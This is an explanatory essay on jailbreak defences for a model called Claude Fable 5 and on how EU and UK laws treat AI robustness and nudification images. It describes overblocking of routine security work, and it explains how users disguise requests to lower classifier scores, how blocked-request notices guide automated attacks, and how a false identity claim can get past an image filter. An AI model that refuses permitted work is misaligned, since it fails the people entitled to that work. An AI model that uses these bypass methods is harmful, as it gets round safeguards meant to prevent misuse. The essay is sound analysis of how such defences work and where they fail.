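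The lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7. A user who gets an answer by disguising one of these has technically jailbroken the system, but only for help that was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The margin resembles the certified radius that protects an image classifier against small changes to a picture, except that nobody can prove a limit on how far a disguise will lower a score. A disguise that lowered it by 0.5 would exceed this margin of 0.3.

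### Handing a request to another model

Anthropic made the large margin less disruptive by passing most blocked requests to a less capable model. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology requests now go to Opus 5. The user receives a notice and an answer labelled with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with that model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so they can edit the message or choose another model. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to set up the hand-off themselves.

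The hand-off makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. If it makes a false alarm a tenth as bad, the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm grows tenfold, so the best threshold falls from $1/(1+\lambda)$ to $1/(1+10\lambda)$. But the second model must lack the dangerous ability, or no model should answer the request. Opus has its own filters and may also refuse.

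The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's message is harmless. An attacker can also use the visible notice to see which attempts failed. That information was enough for the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on other Anthropic filters.

Anthropic makes such searches more expensive by charging for some blocked requests, even when the model hasn't produced any output. It charges for blocked requests involving biology, attempts to copy the model and language-model development, where it says false alarms are rarest. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. This distinction is sensible because charging for false alarms would penalize legitimate users who have already been denied an answer.

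### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only into the safety margin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

It later tested the claim on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain would get the lowest rating on the severity scale Anthropic proposed afterwards.

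Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's invitation, agreed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports her view that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work. Fox Business reports that administration officials described the bypass very differently, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

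The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers demonstrated, but it doesn't settle what the technique could have done on harder targets. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known flaws, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find some of them too. A better test would have been whether the technique also got Mythos 5 to find flaws that no other model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

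### Complaints from security workers

Many security workers had the opposite complaint, that Fable 5 blocked too much. The day after its release, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. But Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports early figures from Anthropic in which at least 95% of sessions ran without a hand-off. Both accounts can be true, because most users don't work in security. Anthropic's help page warns people to expect high rates of hand-off on routine cybersecurity tasks.

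Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the export controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organized the letter, feared the order would discourage American companies from building models for defensive research.

Moussouris also objected to the solution. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so a classifier that interrupts them more often slows defenders down. Attackers can turn to foreign models or models that anyone can download. This objection is strongest for tasks those models can also do. It doesn't apply to abilities that only the most advanced models have, which are the ones Anthropic most wants to protect.

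Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. It estimated that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer per session with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, according to Logan Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell.

The complaints continued, however. techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one, but the safeguards stopped it before it finished the fix. Applying for an exemption would have meant showing identification and waiting several working days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

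## How do laws and standards divide the two?

Anthropic decided for itself how much Claude Fable 5 should block, until the US government responded to a jailbreak with export controls. European Union law now sets some requirements in advance. Rules on resisting attacks and rules on content are mostly in different instruments, which bind different companies.

| Instrument | Subject | Whom it binds |
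|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resisting errors and attacks | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| NIST's AI 100-2 | Names for kinds of attack | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| EU nudification ban | Forbidden images | Developers and professional users of AI systems |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other risks online | Platforms, search engines and other online services |
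| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Mainly services where users share content, and search engines |

The nudification ban belongs to both groups. It is a rule about content, but whether a developer has broken it can depend on how well the system resists attack.

### Rules on resisting attacks

Article 15 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices and software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The terms can confuse readers who know the research, because the paragraph that mentions robustness is about errors and faults, while resistance to attackers comes under cybersecurity. The systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who try to change their use, outputs or performance,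 and their defences must address adversarial examples "where appropriate". A jailbreaker may not count as an unauthorised third party, because they usually have permission to use the system, though not in that way.

Developers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 15 doesn't require them to declare how well it resists attacks.

None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules when the technical standards were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. The digital-rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay leaves people without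 important safeguards for longer.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is already in force. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. A single successful jailbreak is therefore not a breach in itself, and Article 55 doesn't cover jailbreaks that only reveal harmless information.

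The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require changes and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the stronger powers for cases where these aren't enough.

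NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It creates no duties. For generative models it lists four goals: making the system unavailable, making it work incorrectly, extracting private information, and "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's use. Jailbreaks usually belong to the last group. The taxonomy doesn't list what a model should refuse, so a tester needs a separate content policy to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded.

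### The nudification ban

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that make realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum under Article 55.

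For adults, the ban covers pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. It leaves out cartoons and partial nudity, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would probably fall outside it.

A developer breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. Offering a general-purpose image generator also breaks the ban if two conditions are both met. First, the forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification of the system. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

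The regulation doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, but Recital 12, an introductory note on how to read the law, gives examples, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer therefore doesn't need a perfect filter, but a filter well behind competitors' may not be enough. In *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advises developers to prioritize filtering training data and using classifiers on both inputs and outputs.

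A user's circumvention of safeguards does not automatically excuse the developer. The binding text requires safeguards to take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which, according to the recital, includes foreseeable ways of getting around them. A developer has a better defence if the user had to modify the system significantly, perhaps by retraining a downloaded model until it stopped refusing. Even then, under the recital, the developer should respond to reported circumvention with corrections that are reasonable given how it released the model. A company can change a filter for everyone who uses the model on its servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

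Testing these safeguards carries legal risk, because a tester who succeeds may produce illegal material. For child sexual abuse material, the European Parliament and Council preserve exceptions in national law that can cover legitimate red-teaming. The ban on intimate images of adults has no separate exception for testing, but testers can use pictures of people who consent.

### What platform laws cover

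The Digital Services Act was written for companies that carry, store or publish what their users provide. A chatbot's private reply doesn't fit that description well, because the company's own model writes it. If the museum's chatbot insults a visitor, the Act probably doesn't apply. If the visitor posts the reply on a social network, the network has the same duties as for any other post, but it may not have to remove an ordinary insult, since that isn't illegal.

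The Digital Services Act imposes more duties when a chatbot is part of a very large platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including those from a built-in image generator. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission used the Digital Services Act to open an investigation into X over Grok. A chatbot can also count as a very large platform or search engine itself. In either case, the July regulation makes the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for judging the AI system, although the Commission can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

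The platform rules can also help against tools made by companies outside the EU. On the day the nudification ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that the EU framework acts too late. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, counting pages that only used a member's name. Manipulated pictures were live for eight members, all women, and 22 members appeared on pages that linked to tools for making such pictures. They point out that victims usually have to find and report the pictures themselves, and that most of the harm is on small sites outside the strictest rules. They also note that EU law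 sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the US and UK now require it within 48 hours. Their search supports the complaint about small sites, but they ran it before the ban took effect, so it can't show whether the ban will help.

The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, mainly covers search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content. It covers a picture generated by a chatbot once someone posts it on such a service. A chatbot that searches many websites may count as a search engine, and one that can produce pornography may have to check users' ages. But a chatbot that does none of these things and only talks to one user at a time can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

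UK criminal law covers part of what the Act leaves out. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create or solicit an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent (Bailie, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, 2026). The UK also has new offences for making or supplying nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

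### One picture, two prompts

Suppose a company offers an image generator to the public on its own website in December 2026. A man uploads a clothed photograph of a colleague and, without her consent, asks for a realistic nude picture of her. The generator makes one. The company then adds a filter that blocks such requests, but a week later he uses a jailbreak to get the same picture, again without her consent.

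| Rule | Plain request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Does not apply yet, and the generator is probably not high-risk | The same |
| Article 55 | No attack took place | May reveal a gap in testing, but matters only for a systemic risk from a covered model |
| NIST's taxonomy | Not an attack | Misuse enablement |
| Nudification ban, for the company | Very likely a breach | Depends on the safeguards and on how foreseeable the jailbreak was |
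| Platform laws, if he posts the picture | The platform has to deal with an illegal image | The same |
| Criminal law in England and Wales, for the man | An offence | The same offence |

The robustness rules treat the two requests differently but hardly help the colleague in either case. Platform and criminal law protect her equally in both, because they depend on the picture and the lack of consent. The ban's rule on using AI systems probably doesn't apply to the man, since the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. He falls under national criminal law instead.

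For the company, the first picture is an easy case. Anyone could have foreseen the request, the generator would probably fulfil it again, and there was no filter to stop it. The second case depends on which jailbreak the man used. If he only claimed to be the person in the photograph, the company should have expected it, because Grok users had made the same claim. A filter that allowed the request on the basis of that claim would probably not be adequate.

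Now suppose he used an automated search that made hundreds of thousands of attempts. He still wouldn't have modified the system, but the company could argue that its safeguards matched the state of the art and made success very unlikely. A regulator might reply that researchers had already published such attacks, and that an account that triggered the filter thousands of times should have been easy to notice. The law doesn't set the number of attempts a safeguard must withstand. Companies don't have a settled answer yet, because the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

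The company's position gets worse if it ignores a report of the jailbreak. Even if nobody could have foreseen the attack, it may count as observed misuse once someone reports it, and the company must then correct the misuse.

### Will content duties cause over-blocking?

A company can face a fine of up to 7% of its turnover for inadequate safeguards, but the ban contains no penalty for refusing a harmless picture. That gives companies a reason to set very low thresholds for blocking images, which could also block pictures of swimwear, medical illustrations and paintings of nudes.

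The European Parliament and Council answer that the ban is "closely tailored". It allows virtual clothes-fitting, non-realistic art and pictures made with the person's consent, and it requires only reasonable safeguards. That is a good answer to the claim that the law itself requires over-blocking. Companies may still over-block, because a filter usually can't check consent, and blocking all nude pictures of real people is cheaper than building a reliable way to ask for it. This would do little harm, since few people need a chatbot to make nude pictures of them. Over-blocking would do much more harm if lawmakers wrote a similar ban for a vague category such as hateful or misleading text.

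The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove their posts, and requires most platforms to offer a way to complain. Users generally have no equivalent right when a chatbot refuses their request. Giving them one would address over-blocking more directly than weakening the ban.

### Can a regulator enforce robustness without an agreed test?

The objection to the robustness rules is that a company can't know whether it has complied. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act doesn't clearly define any of those three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. There is no obvious pass mark in the research either, since a defence can pass a static test and fail an adaptive one.

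Standards are still being developed. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Until a European standard exists, Article 55 lets developers show compliance by following a code of practice or by proving that their own methods are adequate.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand whatever access an evaluation needs, which may include a model's weights, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's choice of test. It can require a developer to turn off logging that would record the Commission's access, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the test and train against it.

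These powers make it possible to find weak safeguards, but they don't establish how strong a safeguard has to be. A fixed pass mark would go out of date as attackers improved. Regulators could instead specify how skilled the testers must be, how long they work, what access they get, and how quickly the developer must fix what they find. Companies would then know what to do before a release, though they would have no guarantee that the next attack would fail.
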